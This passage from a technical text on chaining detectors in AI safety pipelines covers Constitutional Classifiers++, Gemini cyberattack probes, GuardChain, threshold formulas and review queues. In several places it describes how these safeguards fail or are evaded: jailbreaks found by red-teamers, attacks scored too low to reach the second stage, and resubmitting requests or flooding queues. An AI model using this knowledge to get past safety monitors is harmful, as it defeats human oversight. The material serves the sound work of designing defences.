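Each stage adds up a few simple measurements, called features, and compares the total with a threshold. A feature is a difference in brightness between neighbouring rectangles in the window. The first two features the training program chose compare the eyes with the cheeks and with the bridge of the nose, which are both usually lighter.

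Viola and Jones note in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* that learning algorithms typically minimize total error rather than aim for extremely high detection rates. An early stage of a face detector needs a high detection rate because later stages can remove its false alarms but can't recover a face it misses. Viola and Jones therefore lowered the first stage's threshold until it caught every face in a validation set. At that setting, it also flagged 40% of the windows without faces, but it still removed more than half of the work using only two features.

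They built the rest of the cascade one stage at a time:

1. Choose the lowest acceptable recall and the highest acceptable false alarm rate for each stage, and a target for the whole cascade.
2. Train a new stage, adding features and adjusting its threshold until it meets both limits.
3. Run the cascade built so far over pictures that contain no faces, and collect the windows that it still flags.
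4. Train the next stage on those false alarms, together with the same faces as before. Stop when the whole cascade reaches its target.

The finished face detector in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) had 38 stages and 6,060 features. Viola and Jones report that the second stage used ten features and rejected 80% of non-faces while keeping almost all the faces. The training set contained 4,916 faces and 9,500 pictures without faces.

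Collecting false alarms in this way makes good use of the data. The face-free pictures contained about 350 million windows, far too many to train on, but each stage needed at most 6,000, all of which the earlier stages had mistaken for faces. Each new stage also has a harder task because the remaining windows look more like faces, so at the same recall a later stage has a higher false alarm rate than an earlier one. The same applies to a safety classifier trained on another detector's false alarms. The classifier is fitted to that detector, and replacing the detector changes the inputs the classifier receives.

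#### Ten stages

Viola and Jones illustrate the arithmetic with a ten-stage face detector. Each stage has a recall of 99% and a false alarm rate of 30%, measured on the image windows that reach it. The whole cascade then has a recall of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and a false alarm rate of 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million non-faces. The combined rate is this low even though each stage's false alarm rate would be far too high for a detector working alone.

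Faces are so rare that even a false alarm rate this low isn't excessive. On the test set with 507 faces in 75 million windows, a cascade with these rates would find roughly 460 faces and raise about 440 false alarms.

A chain can tolerate a worse false alarm rate at each stage much more easily than a worse recall. If each stage had a false alarm rate of 40% instead of 30%, three extra stages would bring the total back to about 0.0007%, and recall would fall only from 90% to 88%. But with a recall of 90% per stage instead of 99%, the ten stages would find just 35% of the faces, and adding stages could only lower that. Early stages therefore need very high recall but can tolerate many false alarms.

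#### Speed rather than accuracy

A chain of detectors is not necessarily more accurate than a single large detector. Viola and Jones compared a cascade of ten 20-feature stages with a single 200-feature classifier trained on all the examples used to train the stages. The two were about equally accurate, but the cascade was nearly ten times as fast.

The formula for the average number of features computed per window explains the difference. The first stage of the full detector computes two features for every window. If half of the windows go on to the second stage, which has ten features, the two stages together compute an average of seven features per window. On the large test set, the full 38-stage detector computed an average of about ten features per window, out of more than 6,000 available.

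### A weak first stage

A first stage can filter out nearly everything that a good second stage would have caught. *Escalate or Close* tested this with chains in which a cheap detector ranked all web requests by how suspicious they looked and forwarded the top 20% to a better detector, Jev. The researchers set Jev's threshold so that each chain flagged about 5% of harmless traffic, and they tested the chains on kinds of attack left out of the training data.

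On one of these kinds, Jev alone flagged 99% of the attacks. The chain flagged 19% when its first stage was a simple model based on short sequences of text, and 79% when its first stage was ModernBERT, a small language model. Jev was the same throughout, so the losses came from attacks that the first stage ranked too low to reach Jev.

A set of rules that scored how unusual each request looked did much better, though it had not learned from any attacks. With it as the first stage, the chain flagged 97% of the same attacks and at least 89% of each kind left out of training. But a high average recall can hide a kind of attack that the chain mostly misses. On a collection of recent exploits, the chain flagged 73%, compared with 98% for Jev alone, and it flagged only 29% of attacks that bypass a login. For 80% of the login attacks, the rules gave every request a score of zero, the same as most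 harmless traffic.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

The best-documented chain of detectors in a language-model safeguard is Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic described in January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues developed it in steps and had people attack each version, a practice called red-teaming.

The first system was a version of the older pair of parallel classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies. The second replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which read the reply together with the prompt. The third put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one. The fourth, meant for production, used a linear probe on the protected model's internal activations as its first stage and combined the probe's score with that of a larger classifier.

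| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Live traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming attempts | Found per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply classifiers in parallel | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage chain | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

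A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counts if it scores at least half as well as the answer from a model without safeguards. The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover.

The first two rows show a limit of the formula for parallel layers. Two classifiers that each saw half of an exchange did worse than one that saw all of it, because an exchange can be harmful even when neither half looks harmful alone. A second layer adds little protection when both layers lack the same information.

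The third row is the clearest evidence for the escalation chain, which had practically the same vulnerability rate as the single exchange classifier but used less than a fifth of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues followed the same rule as Viola and Jones. They set the first stage's threshold to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from earlier red-teaming, and accepted that about 10% of all traffic would go on to the second stage. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can tolerate these false alarms because a flagged exchange goes to a more powerful classifier instead of being refused.

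However, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the chain, using substantial effort and automated tools. A universal jailbreak is an attack that works across most questions in a field.

#### How strong the evidence is

The last row is weaker evidence of better protection than it looks, because it rests on a single vulnerability. If the final system were as vulnerable as the oldest one, we would expect 198,000 attempts to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but they are not, because each tester builds on earlier attempts.

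The conditions also changed between campaigns. The systems guarded different Claude models, and testers of the third and later systems had different rewards, some new questions and practice material. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of guarded model matters little, because earlier work found that a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifiers. The cost savings are far too large for these differences to explain.

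The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% measured for the older pair in the side-by-side comparison. Both intermediate systems in that comparison refused less than the final one. Anthropic describes the drop as 87% because it compares the 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%.

#### Where the computing cost goes

The cost formula accounts for most of the savings. In the third system, the first-stage classifier costs about a third as much to run as the second. If running the second stage once costs 1 unit, the average exchange costs:

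1/3 for the first stage + 10% × 1 for the second = 0.433

The first stage contributes 0.333 to this total, or 77%, even though it uses the cheaper model. Escalating fewer exchanges could therefore reduce the total cost by at most 23%.

The chain should reduce compute by a factor of 2.3 compared with running the second stage on everything. The actual reduction relative to the single exchange classifier was a factor of 5.4, but a factor of 3 came from an updated, more efficient second-stage classifier. The chain and the remaining changes therefore account for a factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the calculated 2.3.

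To save much more, the designers needed a first stage that used less computation. A linear probe reuses activations that the protected model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on the open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each word or word fragment. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

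When the first stage uses almost no compute, nearly all the compute goes to escalated exchanges. The probe escalated about 5.5% of live traffic, so at one unit per escalation the average is 0.055 units per exchange, a 7.9-fold reduction from 0.433. Cunningham and colleagues report a reduction of about eightfold. Anthropic says the classifiers add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

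The escalation rate determines nearly all of the compute used. In tests on saved conversations, a probe and a small classifier together outperformed the classifier alone with about a hundredth of the compute, which is possible only if the probe escalates no more than about 1% of conversations. At the 5.5% escalation rate seen on live traffic, the pair uses about one-eighteenth of the compute needed to run the classifier on everything.

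### Combining scores instead of counting flags

Under a strict "all must flag" rule, a chain keeps only a yes or no from each stage. A very suspicious score from the first counts for no more than a borderline one, and a single "no" later on clears the item. The final Anthropic system keeps both scores and computes a weighted sum for every exchange that the probe escalates:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

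The scores are logits, which are positive when a detector rates harm as more likely than not and negative when it rates harm as less likely. Suppose that the system escalates exchanges with a probe score above −1 and refuses those with a final score above 0. (These thresholds are invented, but the weights are the real ones.)

| Exchange | Probe score | Classifier score | Strict rule (both above 0) | Combined score |
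|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −1 | Passes | +1.2, refused |
| B | −0.5 | +2 | Passes | +0.6, refused |
| C | −2 | Would be +6 | Passes | Passes, because the classifier never runs |

If A, B and C are all harmful, the combined score recovers A and B, where one detector is confident and the other mildly disagrees. It can't recover C because the probe's score was too low to trigger the second stage. Had that stage run, the weighted sum would have been +1.6, high enough for a refusal.

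The whole system's recall is therefore the share of unsafe items that the probe escalates, multiplied by the share of those that the combined score flags, so it can't exceed the share that the probe escalates.

The probe rescores the reply as the model writes it, so a later score can still trigger the classifier after a harmless-looking opening. These repeated checks work like parallel layers in that any one can escalate the exchange, so they also give a harmless reply more chances to raise a false alarm.

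#### Why a probe and a classifier work well together

In the example, the combined rule refuses everything the strict rule refuses, and more, so it would refuse more harmless exchanges. A fair comparison must hold the refusal rate fixed. Cunningham and colleagues did this by adjusting every system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They then tested the systems on about 7,000 saved red-teaming exchanges from people whose attempts they had not used to train the classifiers.

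The probe alone did almost as well as the small classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and better than a model about a third of that size. Combining the probe with the small classifier let substantially fewer attacks through than either alone. Combining the two classifiers helped only modestly, even though the second classifier took far more compute to run than the probe.

The likely reason is that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly each pair of detectors ranked the exchanges by suspiciousness. The rankings of the probe and the small classifier correlated less than those of the two classifiers. All the detectors learned from similar data, but the probe reads the protected model's activations, while the classifiers read the text. The weaker correlation doesn't make the probe's and the small classifier's errors independent,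 and both can still miss the same harmful exchanges.

The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges that they used to measure success, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are. Equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and small classifier, so the effect is probably small. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. This is a serious drawback in a detector that refuses requests on its own, but tolerable in a first stage.

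*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applies the same idea within a single detector. It starts with a linear probe's score and adds more complex terms only while the result remains uncertain. These terms refine the score instead of replacing it. The calculation stops as soon as the score is clearly high or low, so a confident early mistake is still final.

### Figures from other systems

Google DeepMind reached similar results with a different arrangement. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a probe looks for requests to help with cyberattacks. It decides the clear cases, both harmless and harmful, and defers only the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model instructed to classify them. (The next section discusses gates with two thresholds.) Deferring about 8% of cases brought the error below that of either detector alone, and a combination of the two could have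 a lower error than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainty ranges for the error are wide and mostly overlap, so the accuracy ranking is less certain than the cost saving.

The two detectors again had different weaknesses. The probe missed fewer of the attacks hidden in very long prompts (3%, against 6% for Flash) and fewer known jailbreaks (2.4% against 8.7%). Flash missed fewer of the attacks spread over several turns of conversation (14%, against 26% for the probe) and fewer newly generated jailbreaks (21% against 42%). Beyond a certain point, deferring more cases to Flash raised the combined error, because Flash's wrong answers replaced correct ones from the probe.

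More recent figures cover newer models but describe whole systems rather than their stages. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its safeguards switched to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions (The Hacker News, 2026). That figure includes justified switches, and it isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers++, which counts single queries. One flag is enough to interrupt a session, so the queries in a session behave like parallel layers. If 0.05% of queries were refused at random, about 5% of 100-query sessions would contain at least one refusal.

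Testers in a public bug bounty for Fable 5 made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media. They found no universal jailbreak and two jailbreaks that worked only for specific tasks. Those two amount to 0.02 per 1,000 attempts, close to the rate for Anthropic's older pair of classifiers, but the two rates use different definitions of success. In a separate automated test, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that most tasks in that test were simple and unlike real cyberattacks.

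When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the company widened the safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable, yet produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. This suggests that interventions fell because the detector improved, not because it became more lenient.

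## Setting the gate's threshold to suit the corrector

Lowering a gate's threshold raises both recall and the false alarm rate, so a designer has to decide how many extra false alarms to accept to catch one more unsafe item. That number depends on what the corrector does with the items it receives, so a threshold that works well when the corrector refuses them can work badly when it rewrites them.

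### Chow's rule

Chow's 1970 paper on the reject option answered a simpler version of this question. A machine that is unsure of a printed character can guess, with a penalty of 1 if it is wrong, or reject the character for a fixed penalty c. It should reject whenever the expected penalty for guessing is more than c. If the best guess has an 85% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.15, so the machine should guess when c is 0.2 and reject when c is 0.1.

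With only two classes, safe and unsafe, the rule rejects items whose probability of being unsafe falls in a middle band. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the classifier calls an item unsafe if that probability is above 80%, safe if it is below 20%, and rejects everything in between. The band disappears once c is above 0.5, because the better of two guesses is wrong at most half the time. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in a form that lets the cost c vary from item to item, as it would if some cases took a reviewer much longer than others.

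Chow's rule assumes that when the machine rejects a character, it incurs a penalty c and a clerk then reads the character correctly. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that this is the special case of a two-stage system in which the second stage never errs. Safety correctors, however, do make errors, and a failed repair seldom does the same harm as breaking a good output.

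### A threshold for a fallible corrector

Let p be the chance that a particular item is unsafe. C(miss) is the cost when an unsafe item leaves the pipeline, C(break) is the cost when the corrector breaks a good item, and h is the cost of handling one flagged item, including computation, delay and any reviewer's time.

Passing the item costs p·C(miss) on average. Flagging it costs p·(1 − s)·C(miss) for failed repairs, plus (1 − p)·b·C(break) for breaks, plus h. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when:

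p·s·C(miss) > (1 − p)·b·C(break) + h

The left side is the harm that the corrector can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the damage and expense it can be expected to cause. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = (b·C(break) + h) / (s·C(miss) + b·C(break))

Suppose the loss is 10 for a miss, 1 for a break and 0.01 for handling, and the break rate is 5%. With a repair rate of 95%, the threshold is 0.06 / 9.55, or about 0.6%. With a repair rate of 30%, it is 0.06 / 3.05, or about 2.0%, so the gate in front of the weaker corrector should flag fewer items.

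A weaker corrector calls for a higher threshold because each flag brings the same expected losses from breaks and handling but is less likely to lead to a successful repair. At the threshold, the gate accepts about 158 false alarms to catch one more unsafe item with the better corrector, and about 50 with the weaker one. If the handling cost per item exceeds s·C(miss), the threshold rises above 100% and nothing is worth flagging.

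The next table shows the effect on a whole gate. It compares four settings of one invented detector, again on 100,000 items of which 1% are unsafe. Each cost is the total for misses, failed repairs, breaks and handling, using the figures above. The refusal repairs every unsafe item it receives and breaks every safe one, and its handling cost is zero.

| Recall | False alarm rate | Cost, rewriter with s = 95% | Cost, rewriter with s = 30% | Cost, refusal |
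|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% | 2,438 | 7,638 | **2,495** |
| 90% | 2% | 1,578 | **7,428** | 2,980 |
| 95% | 6% | **1,341** | 7,516 | 6,440 |
| 98% | 20% | 1,888 | 8,258 | 19,800 + 200 |

The threshold that minimizes loss is different for each corrector, even when the detector and the traffic are the same. Replacing a refusal with a good rewriter without changing the threshold would result in a loss of 2,438 instead of 1,341, missing most of the benefit a better setting could add.

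### Refusal as a third choice

Many pipelines can also refuse an item outright without trying to repair it. If a refusal costs C(break) when the item was safe and nothing otherwise, it is cheaper than sending the item to the corrector when p is above a second threshold:

p** = ((1 − b)·C(break) − h) / ((1 − s)·C(miss) + (1 − b)·C(break))

With the same costs as before, the better rewriter should receive items with between a 0.6% and a 65% chance of being unsafe. Above 65%, the request is probably unsafe anyway, so it isn't worth risking even a 5% chance of a failed repair. The weaker rewriter should receive only items with between a 2.0% and a 12% chance of being unsafe, because items below that range are better left alone and items above it are better refused.

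Chow's rule follows from the same two formulas. If the corrector fixes every error it receives and introduces none, using it incurs a loss of c, and either kind of error incurs a loss of 1, then the thresholds become c and 1 − c.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The formulas are valid only if p is a real probability on the traffic the gate will receive. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) makes the same point about Chow's rule, which is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, and in practice nobody has exact probabilities.

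A common error, but an easy one to correct, is to set the threshold without adjusting for how rare unsafe items are in real traffic. Developers often train detectors on data with about as many unsafe items as safe ones, while real traffic may have one unsafe item in a hundred. At that rate, an item that scores 50% has only a 1% chance of being unsafe, even if the detector was perfectly calibrated on its training data. The thresholds of 0.6% and 2.0% therefore correspond to detector scores of about 38% and 67%. Setting the detector's threshold to 0.6% instead of 38% would flag far too many items.

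The other remedy is to do without probabilities. The designer tries every threshold on labelled items, measures recall and the false alarm rate at each, and picks the one with the lowest total cost, as in the table. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a similar method that searches for the two lowest-cost points on the curve of recall against false alarms, and reports that it did better than Chow's rule on real data. The labelled items still have to resemble the traffic, and the designer still has to supply the costs. Small mistakes in the threshold add little to the total cost, though. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a wrong decision to pass an item on adds only the difference in cost between the two choices, which is close to zero for items near the best threshold.

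### Selective classification and its summary scores

Researchers now study the reject option for learned models as selective classification. They judge a system by its coverage, the share of items the classifier decides itself, and its selective risk, the share of those decisions that are wrong. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) credits both measures to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). Rejecting more items lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk, and each threshold gives one point on a risk–coverage curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the approach to deep neural networks in 2017.

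For a gate, coverage is the share of items that pass untouched, and selective risk is the share of those that are unsafe. The example gate from the residual-error calculation passed 97,120 of 100,000 items, and 100 of the passed items were unsafe, so its coverage was 97% and its selective risk was about 0.1%. Neither figure depends on the corrector, which left another 45 items unsafe and broke 99.

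To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often summarize the risk–coverage curve as one number, usually the area under it (AURC), which *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) still describes as a popular summary. AURC is the selective risk averaged over every level of coverage, so lower is better.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this average gives far too much weight to a few confident mistakes. Selective risk divides the errors by the number of accepted items, which is tiny at low coverage. If the single most confident verdict out of 1,000 is wrong, the selective risk starts at 100% and falls as more items are accepted. The AURC formula gives that error almost 11 times the weight of an error halfway down the ranking.

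Their alternative divides the errors by all items, including the rejected ones. The area under this generalized risk–coverage curve, or AUGRC, is the average share of all items that end up as undetected errors. The most confident error then counts only twice as much as one in the middle. AUGRC also has a simple formula. If a is the classifier's accuracy and q is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

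AUGRC = (1 − q)·a·(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

A classifier with 90% accuracy and a q of 0.9 scores 0.014. With random confidence scores (q = 0.5), it would score 0.05. Improving either accuracy or the ranking always improves the score, which is not true of AURC.

The choice of evaluation metric affects which method looks best. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image data sets, and the top three changed on five of the six when they replaced AURC with AUGRC. In one comparison, AURC favoured the method with lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking. The better method made 446 errors, but a few very confident ones, on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, dominated its AURC. A safety team with a few bad labels in its test set could discard a good detector for the same reason.

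*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) considered AUGRC but used a variant of the older AURC for its main results, to emphasise confident errors. The two measures ranked the study's methods in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.91.

For choosing a gate's threshold, this dispute matters less than a weakness the two scores share. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that AURC estimates the quality of a system whose operator picks the coverage at random, which nobody does with a safety gate. A gate that flags 3% of traffic operates at 97% coverage, so its performance at 40% coverage is irrelevant. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only part of the curve when some of the range doesn't apply. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a method that did best at 50–70% coverage and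 had a good area score, but missed more critical cases at 80% coverage, the level used for the comparison.

Two systems that make errors at the same places in their rankings have identical risk–coverage curves, even if one lets through weapons instructions where the other lets through mild insults. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that no score based only on the curve can tell such systems apart, and that AURC can even give a better score to the system with the more harmful errors. These scores are useful for a first comparison of detectors, but the final choice should be based on the harm from errors at the coverage the pipeline will use.

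### Sending items where the corrector does better

The threshold formula uses one repair rate and one break rate for all items. Ranking items by p is enough if both rates are the same for every item, but usually they aren't. For example, two requests might each have a 1.5% chance of being unsafe, one in English and one in a language that the rewriter handles badly. If the repair rate is 95% for the first and 30% for the second, the first is above its threshold of 0.6% and the second is below its threshold of 2.0%, but a gate that uses only p has to treat them alike.

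Learning to defer addresses this problem. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) studied classifiers that learn when to hand a case to an expert, taking into account how the expert performs on that kind of case. Jitkrittum and colleagues apply the idea to two models in sequence. Their optimal rule is to defer when:

chance that model 2 is right − chance that model 1 is right > cost of running model 2

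Most systems use a simpler rule and defer when model 1 has low confidence. This works as well as the optimal rule if model 2 is equally reliable on every item, because the cases where model 1 is weakest are then also the cases with the most to gain. Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which the simpler rule goes wrong:

- Model 2 is a specialist. Confidence-based deferral sends it difficult items outside its speciality, where it does worse than model 1.
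- Some labels are noisy. Model 1 has low confidence on these items, but model 2 can't predict a random label either, so deferral wastes computation.
- The traffic differs from the training data. Model 1's confidence then no longer indicates how often it is right, and the two models may cope differently with the change.

In a test of the first case, a small general image classifier could defer to a larger model trained on every dog picture but only a few per cent of the other pictures. A rule that used only the small classifier's confidence sent pictures of other things to the dog specialist. A rule that also used the specialist's confidence deferred mainly the dogs and was clearly more accurate. When the larger model had trained on all the pictures, also using its confidence made little difference.

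A gate must decide whether to run model 2 before model 2's output is available, so the researchers trained a small network to predict the benefit from model 1's output alone. This improved on confidence-based deferral in all three situations, but it can also fail. When model 2 had been trained on 8% of the non-dog pictures, its strengths were harder to predict, and one version of the network fitted its training data closely but did badly on new pictures. If model 1's output doesn't indicate where model 2 will err, a learned rule can do no better than plain confidence.

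A safety team can use the same method with its own values for C(miss) and C(break). It runs the corrector on a labelled sample that includes items the gate would pass, and records each item's gain: +10 if the corrector made an unsafe item safe, −1 if it broke a safe item, and 0 otherwise. The team then trains the gate to predict this gain, and the gate flags an item when its prediction exceeds h. The prediction estimates p·s·C(miss) − (1 − p)·b·C(break) directly, with rates that can differ for every item. This method needs a lot of data, because at low prevalence almost every recorded gain is zero.

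An item that the corrector handles poorly may still be dangerous. If the gate learns to keep such items away from the corrector, the pipeline should refuse them or send them to a different corrector. Otherwise, the gate reduces the corrector's workload by letting the hardest attacks through.

### The two-threshold gate for Gemini

Google DeepMind's probe for cyberattack requests works as a gate with two thresholds, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the requests that score between them.

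*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* assigns a weight to each kind of error before setting any threshold. The rate of missed attacks gets a weight of 5, the rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic 50, and the rate of false alarms on harmless security questions 2. Because these weights apply to rates and attacks are rare, a single missed attack can still count for more than a single false alarm on ordinary traffic. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a percentage point of false alarms affects 999 times as many requests as a percentage point of misses. With false alarms weighted ten times as heavily, one missed attack then counts as much as about 100 false alarms. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, it counts as much as about 10,000.

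An earlier version of the work gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5. The table shows the results with both weights for the probe type the team selected.

| Error | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless short security questions flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |
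| Newly generated jailbreaks missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

The team chose the new weight by judgment because it considered the earlier miss rates far too high. The change halved the misses on short attacks and more than tripled the false alarms on ordinary prompts. The threshold may not account for the whole difference, because the weight also determined which of 100 trained copies of the probe the team used.

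The team first deferred cases within a symmetrical margin around the probe's threshold, then set the two ends of the band independently. The second method starts by sending every case to Flash, then gradually returns cases to the probe from the top and bottom of the probe's ranking. At each step, it takes cases from whichever end adds the least error per Flash call saved. The band can therefore be wider on the side where the probe is less reliable.

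The best policy for meeting an exact computing budget may be to choose at random between two pairs of thresholds. The team warns against this because an attacker could resubmit a request until it got the more lenient pair. The setting with the lowest error never requires a random choice.

The paper gives two figures for the share of requests deferred at the best setting, 8% in one place and about 3% in another. A service with ten million requests a day would make 800,000 calls to Flash at the first rate and about 300,000 at the second. Either volume may be affordable with a model, but a team of human reviewers could not handle even the smaller one.

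### A threshold tuned in isolation

Developers often choose a detector's threshold to maximise F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 equals twice the number of unsafe items caught, divided by the number flagged plus the number that are unsafe. Flagging one more item, with probability p of being unsafe, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only when p is more than half the current F1. A detector whose best F1 is 0.9 therefore gets a threshold of 45%, regardless of the loss from a miss or what the corrector does. In the invented example above, F1 is highest at the first setting, where the loss with the good rewriter is 82% higher than at that rewriter's best setting.

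*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a threshold can disrupt a whole chain. Its system, GuardChain, checks a prompt with fixed text patterns, then with a light classifier on a CPU, and then with a small neural model on a GPU. The light classifier escalates a prompt whose score is within 0.15 of the classifier's decision threshold.

Tuning for F1 had put that threshold at 0.15 on a toxicity dataset, so the margin covered every score from 0 to 0.30. Only 8% of the comments were toxic and most scored low, so 99.5% of them went to the neural model, which uses the most resources of the three stages. The same margin escalated 1.9% of ordinary jailbreak prompts. Majhi and colleagues conclude that each task needs its own margin, and note that a margin of 0.05 would have limited escalation on toxicity to scores between 0.10 and 0.20.

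The neural model also detected toxicity poorly, because later training on jailbreaks had overwritten much of what it had learned about toxic language. Alone, it caught 89% of toxic comments, but only 18% of its flags were right, which implies that it flagged about 35% of harmless comments. The escalation rule used the first classifier's uncertainty without considering whether the next stage would do better. GuardChain's reported F1 on toxicity rose slightly with the wider margin, from 0.77 to 0.80. But the study reports that it did not compute all its toxicity scores the same way, so it is hard to tell whether the extra computation helped.

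Adding a stage can make a pipeline worse even when few items reach that stage by mistake. The light classifier by itself had an F1 of 0.968 on jailbreaks. With the text patterns in front of it, F1 fell to 0.909, most likely because the patterns blocked harmless prompts before they reached the classifier.

#### Confident misses

A margin around the threshold can help only with items the first classifier is unsure about. Majhi and colleagues tested GuardChain on attacks from five sources left out of training. The patterns and the light classifier missed 2,307 of 3,196 attacks. Escalation to the neural model recovered 397 of these, but 1,910 still got through, nearly all because they scored too low to be escalated. When run on every item, the neural model caught 97.5% of the attacks.

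A wider margin recovers more of these attacks but also escalates more prompts. In a test on prompts disguised with misspellings and invisible characters, widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.35 raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.82. It also raised the share of prompts escalated from 6% to 55%, so the gate was saving less than half the work.

Majhi and colleagues also tried a learned router in place of the fixed margin. It used the first classifier's score and five simple features of the text, such as its length, to predict which prompts to escalate. They set its threshold to maximise accuracy minus 0.05 times the share escalated, so 20 escalations counted as much as one error. On ordinary jailbreaks, the router escalated only 1.1% of prompts and had an F1 of 0.980, compared with 0.971 for a fixed margin. On disguised prompts, its F1 was 0.31, worse than both the fixed margin (0.39) and the first classifier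 alone (0.35).

The router had trained only on undisguised text, where a confident first classifier is usually right, and it still relied on that confidence when it was no longer justified. In Jitkrittum and colleagues' experiments, learned rules handled a change in traffic better, but only the frequency of each class changed, and the first model's output still indicated which class an image probably belonged to. A learned gate needs examples of the changes it will meet, and these may not exist for new attacks. A fixed margin is cruder, but it depends less on patterns in the training data that may no longer hold.

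### When reviewers are scarce

If the corrector is a person, the number of items the team can read often limits the flag rate. Suppose a pipeline receives 100,000 items a day and its reviewers can handle 500. The flag rate then can't exceed 0.5%, whatever threshold the formula gives. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes Pietraszek's method, which minimises the cost of errors while keeping the share of rejected cases below a set limit.

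Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a cap on the share deferred is equivalent to a price on each deferral. In practice, the designer ranks items by the expected gain from review and flags the top 500. The gain on the last of these is the price. If reviewers repair 95% of unsafe items and break 5% of safe ones, and the last item to fit has a 5% chance of being unsafe, the price is 0.05 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.95 × 0.05 × 1, or about 0.43. The shortage of reviewers raises h from 0.01 to 0.43. It also shows what another reviewer would be worth: each extra review would save 0.43, less what the review itself costs. (These rates are assumptions. Measuring reviewers' own errors is a matter for the next section.)

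The ranking changes if the system can also refuse. With the losses used here, refusing has a lower expected loss than passing once an item has more than a 9% chance of being unsafe. Review helps most near that point, where passing and refusing have equal expected losses and a review reduces the loss by about 0.82. At a 50% chance, the reduction is only about 0.23, and at 90% a review has a higher expected loss than a refusal. Putting the most suspicious items first in the queue would use reviewers' time on items that the system could have refused without them.

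A daily limit also needs a rule for the items that exceed it. If the system passes them all, an attacker can fill the queue with borderline requests and then send the harmful one. If it refuses them all, the attacker can use the same tactic to deny service to ordinary users. The system can instead refuse the surplus items above the 9% point and pass those below it. The threshold for review should also depend on how fast items arrive. A reviewer who needs five minutes per item can complete 12 an hour, so a team that promises a decision within an hour can't use spare capacity from the morning to handle an evening surge.

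## Testing the corrector on the cases the gate sends it

The best threshold for a gate depends on how often the corrector repairs unsafe items and breaks safe ones. Developers often take both rates from a separate test of the corrector on whatever items were available. In operation, the corrector receives only the items the gate flags, and it may perform worse on those than it did in the test.

### How the gate changes the mix

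In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 items are unsafe. The gate flags 90 of them, along with 1,998 of the safe items (2%), so only about 4% of the items that reach the corrector need correcting.

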